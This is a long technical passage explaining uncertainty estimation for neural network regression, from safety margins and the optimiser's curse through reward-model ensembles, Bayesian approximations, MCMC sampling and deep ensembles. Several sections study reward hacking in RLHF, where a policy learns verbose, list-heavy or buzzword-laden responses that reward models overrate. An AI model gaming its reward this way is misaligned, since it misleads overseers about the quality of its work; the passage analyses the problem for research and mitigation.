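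Whether the second premise holds depends on the system, and many regression networks drive no safeguard. The cooling controller that Google put in charge of its data centres in 2018 did use one. According to ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*, neural networks read hundreds of sensors every five minutes and predicted how different actions would change energy consumption, which is a regression task. DeepMind (2018), which built the controller, explains that the system calculated its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and discarded those with low confidence. A second layer of checks then vetted the chosen action. If the system had been overconfident about some unusual action, the filter would have let it through, and safety would have depended on the other checks.

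Zillow, an American property company, shows what underestimating forecast error can cost. In 2018 it began buying homes to resell, which required price forecasts. It closed the business in November 2021 because, its chief executive said, the unpredictability of prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Michigan Public (2021) reports that the programme lost about $304 million in one quarter, when Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. Better error bars might have led Zillow to buy fewer homes or offer less, but they might not have saved the business. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow also blamed the amount of capital it needed.

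### What a halved standard deviation does to a safety margin

Suppose a controller has to keep a temperature below a limit. It predicts the temperature with a Gaussian error and keeps the prediction $k$ stated standard deviations below the limit. If the true standard deviation is $r$ times the stated one, the temperature exceeds the limit with probability

$$P(\text{breach}) = \Phi(-k/r),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With a margin of three and a correct standard deviation, the controller breaches the limit in 0.135% of cases, or one in 740. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, the margin is really only 1.5 standard deviations. The breach rate is then 6.7%, or one in 15, about fifty times higher.

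| Margin in stated standard deviations | Breach rate if the stated value is right | If the true value is 1.5 times as large | If the true value is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.38% | 2.3% |

A wider margin lowers the breach rate in every column, but it also makes that rate more sensitive to errors in the standard deviation. The halved standard deviation multiplies the breach rate by seven at a margin of two and by about 700 at a margin of four, where a designer who asks for one breach in 30,000 gets one in 44. These figures also assume Gaussian errors. If large errors are more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts, the breach rate at a wide margin will be higher than intended even when the standard deviation is right.

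### The cost of needless caution

If the stated standard deviation is instead twice the true one, a margin of three stated standard deviations equals six true ones, and the controller breaches the limit about once in a billion cases. The cooling plant then uses more energy than it needs to. In other settings, the same excess caution can make a car brake unnecessarily or lead a doctor to withhold a drug that would have helped the patient.

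False alarms also lead people to stop responding to alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 cases are dangerous. An alarm that sounds for all 10 and for 90 harmless cases is right one time in ten. If inflated uncertainty raises the number of false alarms to 990, the alarm is right one time in a hundred. An operator who then ignores half of the alarms at random will miss about five of the dangerous cases. Widening every interval is therefore a poor substitute for calibration.

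### The optimiser's curse

A system that chooses among options by their predicted value also selects difficult inputs itself, because it tends to choose options whose value it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose three investments all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so an investor who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 investments, the expected disappointment is about 2. Each estimate is right on average, but it is more likely to be the highest when its error is positive. In a later correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.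 The highest estimate then more often belongs to the investment with the highest true value.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. If the true values have a Gaussian prior with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $V$ has an error with standard deviation $s$, the expected true value is

$$\hat v = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(V-m).$$

The less certain the estimate, the further the correction moves it towards the prior mean. Let the prior mean $m$ be 8 and the prior standard deviation $\tau$ be 2. Option A has an estimate of 10 with an error of 1, and option B has an estimate of 12 with an error of 5. The corrected values are 9.6 for A and 8.6 for B, so A is the better choice. But if the model understates B's error as 1, B's corrected value is 11.2 and B again ranks above A. The correction works only if the stated uncertainties are about right. A search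 over many options will also tend to find those with an overestimated value and an understated error, since these keep a high score after the correction.

Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post that explains the result, raised two objections. First, when every option has the same prior and the same error, the correction lowers the high estimates without changing their order, so it removes the disappointment but does not improve the choice. Second, it is unclear where the prior should come from. A hierarchical Bayesian model partly answers the second objection by estimating the prior from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did a paper the blogger co-wrote a year later.

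### Reward models as regressors under search

The curse grows with the number of options, and the training of AI chatbots involves a search over a great many. A reward model is a regression network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$ for the quality of the response. Its training data are usually pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. The standard assumption is that the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends on the difference between their scores:

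$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}} .$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts a language model, called the policy, so that its responses score highly. It usually includes a KL penalty for moving far from the original model. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

Both methods find responses that are good and responses that the reward model overrates. When the score keeps rising but the true quality does not, researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. It typically produces repetitive or long-winded answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, stresses that the reward model must be reliable in the regions that optimisation will reach, as well as accurate on existing labels. The distribution shift in this setting comes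 from the system's own optimisation.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound how much best-of-n sampling overestimates quality. If the errors in the scores have standard deviation $s$ and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the highest score among $K$ responses overstates that response's quality by at most $s\sqrt{2\log K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset. This bound is $2.6s$ for 32 responses and $4.3s$ for 12,500, and it keeps growing slowly as $K$ increases.

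An overrated response can also make training penalise a good one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives 8 points to a short, useful answer and 20 to a long one full of bold type and buzzwords. GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts the group's average score, here 9, from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The useful answer gets −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66, so training discourages the useful answer.

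### What ensembles of reward models achieved

If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can identify a doubtful score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges, and in some runs they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

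In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. Taking the lowest score or penalising the variance prevented overoptimisation, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

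Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula. Given a predictive distribution for the reward $r$, it replaces the score with

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means more caution. As $\beta$ grows, the result approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ falls to zero it approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. The penalty depends on the variance, so a reward model that states half the true standard deviation receives only a quarter of the penalty it should. Chance adds to the problem: Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimated from five members at about 71%.

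In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time. This disagreement made the ensembles useful. In best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by an ensemble of separately pretrained models beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. All three figures may be too high because they were measured with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data.

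### Errors that every member shares

Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the ensemble members shared. In the preference data for assistant responses, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people had preferred were only slightly longer. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves into regions far from the training data where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way, so their agreement looks like confidence.

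Afrin and Shihab give the arithmetic. Let $J$ judges have errors of variance $\sigma^2$ with an average correlation of $\rho$ between them. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho),$$

where disagreement is the variance of the scores across judges, once any constant offsets between the judges are removed. With five judges and a correlation of 0.9, averaging leaves 92% of a single judge's error variance, while the disagreement shows only 8%.

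Combining the judges' scores in a different way cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long responses by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be if long responses really were better by that amount. Only outside evidence, such as a verified answer, can distinguish the two cases. In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They also tested how well judges chose among 32 responses to school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the mean. The model that wrote the responses solved only 3% of the problems, so the test provides little evidence about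 stronger models.

It is also unclear which uncertainty method is best. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of one network), and a Bayesian treatment of the final layer. No method was best in every case, and starting from a model already tuned to score responses often mattered more than the choice of method. The comparison used fixed test sets and no reinforcement learning, so it does not show how the methods perform once a policy starts to exploit them.

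Ensembles also take more compute to train or run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) points out. Pan and colleagues use a single reward model that outputs quantiles, adjust its intervals with a conformal step, and give responses with wide intervals less weight in training. They report less reward hacking on three datasets. However, their calibration examples come from the reward model's training distribution, so the coverage guarantee weakens as the policy learns and drifts away from that distribution.

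*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed dataset increased reward hacking when the model later trained on responses it generated itself. Where the members of the reward ensemble disagreed, the policy quickly found responses that some of them scored too highly.

### Objections and replies

Good average calibration can hide a subgroup whose uncertainty is dangerously understated. Suppose the controller's stated standard deviation is right for 95% of inputs and half the true value for the other 5%. Its 90% intervals then contain 88.4% of targets, a shortfall that a test on 500 cases could easily miss. With a margin of three stated standard deviations, the overall breach rate is 0.46% instead of 0.135%, and 72% of the breaches come from the small group. Testing calibration within groups as well, including cases close to the limit, can help, but only for the groups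 someone thinks to test. A low calibration error therefore cannot by itself establish that a system is safe.

A second objection is that no uncertainty estimate accounts for possibilities outside the model class. If a sensor fails in a way that no candidate function can represent, the candidates may all agree on a wrong prediction. Rudner and Toner agree, and conclude that designers must allow for a confident model being wrong. Designers can do this by adding safeguards that do not depend on the model's own uncertainty, like the second layer of checks in Google's data centres. The KL penalty is such a safeguard in RLHF, because it limits how far the policy can move regardless of the reward model's confidence, but it also limits real improvements to the policy.

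Operators may also ignore or misread the uncertainty estimates. Rudner and Toner say that interface design and training make a large difference, and that operators need to understand when and why the estimates may be unreliable. Another option is to let the system act on the uncertainty automatically, as the cooling controller did when it discarded low-confidence actions. This avoids operator inattention, but it also removes a person who might have noticed that an error bar was wrong.

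## Approximate Bayesian inference over the weights

Bayesian inference takes its error bars from the range of networks that are consistent with the training data. With the constant $p(D)$ that makes the posterior sum to one, Bayes' rule reads

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The predictive distribution needs a second integral over the weights, the posterior average of the networks' predictions.

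In regression, the likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is usually a Gaussian centered on the network's output. The prior $p(\theta)$ is usually an independent Gaussian with mean zero over each weight.

The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, since it takes a single pass through the training data. The two integrals have no closed form because the outputs depend nonlinearly on the weights, and approximating them by summing over a grid is infeasible. A network with one input, 50 hidden units and one output has 151 weights and biases, so a grid with ten values for each would have $10^{151}$ points.

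The posterior also has many peaks. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function, so every good setting of this small network's weights has about $3 \times 10^{64}$ equivalent copies. An approximation can miss these copies without harm, because they all make the same predictions. But the posterior contains networks that make different predictions too, and an approximation that misses those will usually understate the uncertainty.

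Practical methods either replace the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$ or sample from the posterior without computing $p(D)$. Both usually predict by averaging the predictive distributions of $M$ sampled networks.

### Variational inference with independent weights

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. One chooses a family of simple distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. In the most common version, known as mean-field, each weight has its own Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, independent of all the others. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It contains the unknown $p(D)$, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising a quantity that does not, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

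$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \sum_{n} \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. Each training step draws a random number $\epsilon_i$ from a standard Gaussian for every weight, sets the weight to $\mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon_i$, runs the network, and adjusts the means and standard deviations by gradient descent. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, notes that this method doubles the number of learnable parameters and slows both training and prediction.

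Independence is the most damaging assumption because it can make the approximate posterior much too narrow. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights precisely but barely constrain either one, so that their posterior correlation is −0.99. The closest independent Gaussians have a variance of $1-0.99^2$ times the true one, which makes each standard deviation only 14% of its true value. A wider distribution would include many pairs with the wrong sum, which the KL divergence penalises heavily.

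Allowing correlations between all the weights would remove the restriction, but a full covariance matrix has 11,476 distinct entries for the 151-weight network and half a trillion for a network with a million weights.

### Monte Carlo dropout

During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on at prediction time as well. One runs the network many times, for example 100, with different units switched off, and uses the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their variance as a measure of uncertainty. The method is popular largely because it adds no parameters and requires no change to training if the network already uses dropout.

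MC dropout is linked to Bayes' rule by interpreting dropout training as variational inference, with an approximate posterior $q$ in which each weight is either its trained value or zero. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) objects that this $q$ puts all its probability on a finite set of points, and that the dropout rate, which sets their probabilities, is arbitrary. For example, if a model has a single weight with a trained value of 2 and a dropout rate of 10%, the weight at prediction time is 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6 after ten training points or a million. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but here it does so only if someone also changes the dropout rate or the regularisation. Osband and colleagues made this criticism of dropout in linear models in 2018.

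### The Laplace approximation and SWAG

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. Training with a penalty on the squared weights finds a peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior. Around that peak $\hat\theta$, a second-order Taylor expansion of the log posterior gives a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a version of the curvature that needs only first derivatives. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the same prior variance $\tau^2$ for every weight, it gives

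$$\Sigma = \Big[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n g(x_n)\,g(x_n)^{\top} + \frac{1}{\tau^2} I\Big]^{-1},$$

where $g(x_n)$ is the gradient of the output at $x_n$ with respect to the weights. Computing the gradients takes one backward pass per training example. The inversion is the larger cost, since it grows with the cube of the number of weights. For a million weights, just storing the matrix takes about four terabytes.

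This Gaussian keeps the correlations between weights that mean-field inference discards. But the original method draws weights from it and runs the network with them, and the resulting functions often fit the data badly. In the one-dimensional test by Foong, Li and colleagues, the error bars filled the entire plot.

A model with two weights, $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$, shows why. If the data fix the slope at 1, the plausible weights lie along the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, and the peak is close to $(1, 1)$. The Gaussian extends along the tangent to the curve there. With a prior standard deviation of 1, moving one standard deviation along the tangent gives a sampled network with weights of 1.71 and 0.29, so its slope is 0.5 instead of 1. The linearised version of the method replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the trained weights. This avoids the problem because the expansion's output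 does not change along the tangent.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian), which Maddox and colleagues proposed in 2019, fits a Gaussian to a series of recorded weights without computing the curvature. After ordinary training, gradient descent continues with a fairly high, constant learning rate, so the weights keep moving around the solution, and SWAG records them at intervals. The covariance combines a separate variance for each weight with correlations estimated from the last few records, often about 20. This requires some extra training and storage for about 20 more copies of the weights. SWAG assumes that the recorded weights are spread in roughly the shape of the posterior, but the size of that spread depends on the learning rate and the batch size, which do not appear in Bayes' rule. Like the Laplace approximation, SWAG covers only the neighbourhood of one solution.

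### Why shallow networks miss the uncertainty between clusters

The noisy cubic had no data between −2 and 2, and a good method should be less certain there than at the edges of the gap. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that some popular approximations limit how uncertain the network can be there. Their theorems concern networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output $\psi(a) = \max(0, a)$. With independent Gaussian weights, the variance of the output anywhere in this gap is at most the sum of the variances at its two edges. With dropout on the hidden units, the variance in the gap is at most the larger of the two edge variances.

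If the standard deviation is 1 at both edges of the gap, it can reach at most 1.4 in the middle with mean-field inference and at most 1 with dropout. The predictions of the three networks that illustrated the gap earlier had a standard deviation of 4.9 there.

The proof starts from the output, a weighted sum of the hidden units. If the output weights $w_i$ and the output bias $b$ are independent and the first layer is fixed, then

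$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to unit $i$, a linear function of $x$. Each squared term is zero up to some point and then rises as a parabola, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions is also convex, and a convex function cannot have a bump in the middle. This settles the case of dropout. Mean-field inference also has random weights in the first layer, whose contribution is not convex but obeys similar limits, hence the slightly looser bound.

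The limit does not apply to correlated weights, because their effects can cancel. For example, three hidden units that switch on at −2, 0 and 2, with output weights of 1, −2 and 1, add up to a tent with a height of 2 at $x = 0$ and exactly zero outside the gap. If one random factor with a standard deviation of 3 multiplies all three weights, the prediction at $x = 0$ has a standard deviation of 6, and the fit to the data does not change. If the weights instead vary independently, with standard deviations of 3, 6 and 3, the standard deviation of the prediction is still 6 at $x = 0$, but it is 17 at $x = 2$. Mean-field inference therefore has to reduce the variation of the weights to fit the data, which also reduces the uncertainty in the gap.

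No choice of prior or optimiser can fix this, since the limit applies to every distribution in the family. Exact inference does not have this problem. On a test with two clusters of data, Foong, Burt and colleagues found that long-run sampling and the exact infinite-width solution agreed almost perfectly, and both gave clearly higher uncertainty between the clusters than at the data. Mean-field inference and dropout gave no higher uncertainty between the clusters than at the data.

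Adding a second hidden layer removes the limit in principle. One unit in that layer can compute the desired mean and another the desired standard deviation, so the network can represent any continuous mean and variance. But variational inference did not find such solutions. In deeper networks, including some with four or more hidden layers, the standard deviations between the clusters were often about a tenth of what exact inference gave. Foong, Burt and colleagues even started the optimisation from a distribution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, and maximising the ELBO removed it, so the objective must be at least part of the cause.

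The missing uncertainty can also make a model choose the wrong data to learn from. In one experiment on a ship-propulsion dataset, each model picked the 50 measurements it was most uncertain about. Mean-field inference with one hidden layer ended with an error of 0.94 using these points, compared with 0.15 using random ones. The infinite-width solution did better with the points it picked, with an error of 0.04 instead of 0.12.

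### Why wide mean-field networks ignore the data

Making the network wider does not help either. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that as the hidden layers widen, the best mean-field approximation's predictions converge to the prior's predictions, as if the network had not been trained. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise of constant variance and an odd activation function such as tanh, for which $\phi(-a) = -\phi(a)$.

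The argument has three steps:

1. If the weights into the hidden units have mean zero, an odd activation makes the average output of each unit zero too. The mean prediction can move away from zero only if the weight means do, and the KL term charges for their squares. In a network of width $M$, with the usual scaling of each layer by $1/\sqrt{M}$, the mean prediction is at most a constant times $\mathrm{KL}/\sqrt{M}$.
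2. The KL term of the best approximation cannot exceed a limit that does not depend on $M$, because a fixed dataset offers only a limited gain in fit.
3. The mean prediction therefore shrinks to zero as $M$ grows. A similar argument returns the variance to its prior value.

The KL penalty for treating the weights as independent explains the result. Halving the standard deviation of one weight, starting from a standard Gaussian prior, adds 0.32 to the KL term. Halving the spread of the outputs this way in a network with 10,000 output weights requires halving the standard deviation of every one, which adds about 3,200. A distribution with correlations could instead narrow only the one combination of weights that matters. Making that combination 100 times narrower adds 4.1, regardless of the network's width.

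The bounds are too loose to be useful at ordinary widths, but the effect appeared at widths well below those they require. For a network trained on two points with targets of −1 and 1, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of zero at widths above 1,000. Coker and colleagues also show that the theorem fails for ReLU, by constructing a dataset that a very wide ReLU network does learn. Still, the fit worsened with width on every dataset they tried, for both activations. Practitioners often give the KL term less weight, which improves the fit, but the result no longer approximates the posterior under the stated prior.

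### Markov chain sampling

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior. It moves through the space of weights by a random rule that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The rule uses only ratios of posterior densities or gradients of their logarithm, and $p(D)$ drops out of both.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which Radford Neal applied to neural networks in the 1990s, treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where more probable weights are lower. Each iteration gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error. Every step requires the gradient over the whole training set. Methods such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics reduce the computation by using small batches of data,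 and they add noise to the updates, but their samples are biased.

For years HMC was too slow for all but small networks. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on modern image and text classifiers, using 512 of Google's AI chips, to provide a reference for judging faster methods. Their run on one image dataset took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. HMC had better accuracy and log-likelihood than an ensemble of 50 networks, and on small regression problems it generally matched or beat the approximations described above. Deep ensembles matched HMC's predictions more closely than mean-field inference did.

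However, HMC did worst of all the methods on corrupted images. When the corruption was strong, even a single ordinary network did better. An accurate approximation to the posterior can therefore still generalise badly to unfamiliar inputs.

### Chains that start from trained networks

Much of the cost of sampling comes from finding the good regions in the first place. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, leave that job to ordinary training. Their method, MILE, works as follows:

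1. Train several networks from different random starting points, as for a deep ensemble.
2. Start one chain at each trained network, using the optimiser's learning rate as the initial step size.
3. Run 50,000 warm-up steps, during which the sampler tunes itself, and discard them.
4. Run 10,000 more steps and keep every tenth or every hundredth network.
5. Average the predictions of all the networks kept from all the chains.

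The warm-up is necessary because a trained network is near a peak of the posterior, and in high dimensions most of the probability lies away from the peak. In a standard Gaussian with 151 dimensions, for example, a typical sample is about 12 standard deviations from the centre.

In MILE's sampler, the particle moves at constant speed, and the gradient and a little random noise change only its direction. The sampler has no accept-or-reject step, so its samples are only approximately from the posterior, but it keeps its steps small enough that the numerical error matters less than the other errors. Each chain needs 120,000 gradient evaluations, compared with up to 1.1 million for an earlier version of the approach that used the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a self-tuning form of HMC.

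The extra time was modest for networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. These are average times in minutes:

| Dataset | Training the ensemble | Added by MILE | Added by NUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.62 | 0.84 | 2.25 |
| Bikesharing | 5.67 | 5.40 | 48.29 |
| Concrete | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| Energy | 0.39 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| Protein | 12.37 | 19.50 | 152.85 |
| Yacht | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

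Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues summarise the total time as about twice that of the ensemble alone, but their figures range from two to five times, with the highest ratio on the smallest dataset. MILE had a lower RMSE and a better log-likelihood than the ensemble on all six datasets. Prediction also takes more computation, because ten chains with 1,000 networks each require 10,000 passes per prediction, compared with ten for the ensemble. Keeping only 100 networks per chain reduces this to 1,000.

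A fairer comparison would give the ensemble the same total budget. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, report such a comparison on the airfoil data. The ensemble needed 35 members to match the log-likelihood of a single chain, and training them took longer than sampling the chain. They conclude that sampling now takes about as much computation as optimisation. Arvanitis, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026), in *bde*, a paper on a software package for MILE, are more cautious and say that sampling still generally takes more computation than competing methods. The two papers share authors with each other and with the original work on MILE, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

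MILE also needs the gradient over the full dataset at every step, which rules out very large datasets. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao et al., 2026) adapts the sampler to small batches. The gradient noise from the batches can replace the noise the sampler would otherwise add, but only if it is equally strong in all directions. In practice it is not, which biases the samples. To address this, the adapted sampler rescales each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise and, for large networks, rejects steps with an unusually large numerical error.

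With the same number of passes through the data, the method's log-likelihood came close to that of full-batch MILE on two of three regression datasets. On the third, energy, it was worse, at 2.02 compared with 2.20 for MILE. The method also ran on an image network with 22 million weights. Some bias remains because the rescaling treats each weight separately.

### What the data leave undetermined

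Ten or so short chains can give useful information about a posterior with thousands of dimensions. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation, which is that the posterior is simply the prior in most of those dimensions.

Their simplest example is a linear network with $M$ hidden units, $f(x) = \sum_m w_{1,m} w_{2,m}\,x$. It has $2M$ weights, but the data can determine only the slope. Suppose the slope is 1, there are 100 units and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. In the posterior, each weight then has a mean of zero and almost exactly its prior variance, and the two weights of a unit have a covariance of only 0.01. These 100 covariances add up to a slope of 1. The joint posterior fixes the slope at that value, whereas under the prior it has a standard deviation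 of 10. Someone who looked at the weights only one or two at a time would miss almost all of this change.

For general networks, the Laplace method gives a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, with covariance $\Sigma$. If a change in the weights does not affect the output at any training input, it is orthogonal to every gradient $g(x_n)$, and its variance under $\Sigma$ is exactly the prior variance $\tau^2$. The cubic has 20 data points and the small network has 151 weights, so at least 131 independent directions have this property. Some of them, such as shifting output weight from one unit to an identical one, do not change the function anywhere. Others, such as the tent, preserve the fit to the training data but change the predictions in the gap, which creates the uncertainty there.

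This also clarifies what goes wrong in wide mean-field networks. Individual weights look like the prior under both the true posterior and the mean-field approximation. But in the true posterior, the correlations between weights hold the information learned from the data, and a factorised distribution cannot represent them. Kobialka and colleagues found a rich pattern of correlations in their samples from larger networks and no sign that these networks were unaffected by the data.

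The log-likelihood on test data levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, both for a fully connected network on the airfoil data and for an image classifier. That is encouraging, but it does not prove that the chains covered the posterior, because they all started from networks trained in the same way and could all miss the same region. A plateau on ordinary test data is also weak evidence about predictions in a gap in the training data. The theory is limited too, since it describes the neighbourhood of good solutions and its exact results are mainly for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

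### Is a Gaussian prior a reasonable belief about functions?

If the posterior equals the prior in most directions, the prior matters a great deal. Few people have beliefs about individual weights, so a prior has to be judged by the functions it implies, which can be absurd. Foong, Burt and colleagues point out that a standard Gaussian on every weight of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units gives outputs with a standard deviation of about 1,000, for targets whose standard deviation is 1. This happens because each ReLU layer of that width multiplies the spread by about five. Dividing the prior variance by the number of inputs to each layer corrects the scale but does not guarantee that the functions have a sensible shape.

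Wenzel and colleagues raised a more serious doubt in 2020, when they found that Bayesian networks predicted better with a "cold" posterior, which is narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes. Narrowing the posterior should not help if the model and prior are correct, and they suspected that the Gaussian prior was the problem.

Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which does not fit neatly into Bayes' rule. Without augmentation, the ordinary posterior did about as well as any cold one. They also found that results barely changed over a wide range of prior variances, or when they replaced the Gaussian with either of two other distributions. The architecture seemed to matter more than the prior. Kobialka and colleagues argue from symmetry that a prior should treat hidden units alike because they are interchangeable, and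 that a Gaussian with one variance for all weights does so.

This defence is weaker for regression because most of the evidence comes from classification. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the prior variance has little effect because larger weights push predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1, where they saturate. The output of a regression network has no such bounds. Along a direction in weight space that the data do not constrain, doubling the prior standard deviation doubles the spread of the predictions to first order.

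The choice of prior makes almost no difference near the training data, so a good score on an ordinary test set is only weak evidence for the prior. In the gap in the cubic's training data, the prior largely determines the width of the error bar. Tran and colleagues therefore proposed in 2020 to express a belief about functions as a Gaussian process and derive the prior on the weights from it.

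## Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty without computing a posterior. One trains the same network several times from different random starting weights and treats the disagreement between the trained networks' predictions as the uncertainty. Combining neural networks to improve accuracy goes back at least to Hansen and Salamon in 1990. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed using ensembles to estimate uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*.

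### The algorithm and the mixture it produces

For regression, the method has four steps:

1. Build a network with a mean output and a variance output, as Nix and Weigend did. Keep the variance positive with a smooth function and add a small constant such as $10^{-6}$.
2. Draw $M$ sets of starting weights at random. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Train each network on the whole dataset with the Gaussian NLL, shuffling the examples differently each time. The networks do not interact, so they can train in parallel.
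4. At a new input, average the $M$ predictive distributions with equal weights.

The average is a mixture of $M$ Gaussians. Its mean and variance are

$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\sigma_m^2(x) + \mu_m^2(x)\big) - \mu_*^2(x).$$

The variance is again the mean of the variances plus the variance of the means, taken over $M$ networks instead of a distribution over weights. To make quantiles easy to compute, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

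Suppose three members predict the strength of a concrete sample. Their means are 30, 36 and 45 megapascals, with standard deviations of 2, 3 and 4. The combined mean is 37. The average variance is 9.7 and the variance of the means is 38, so the total variance is 47.7, which gives a standard deviation of 6.9. Disagreement between the members accounts for about 80% of the total variance.

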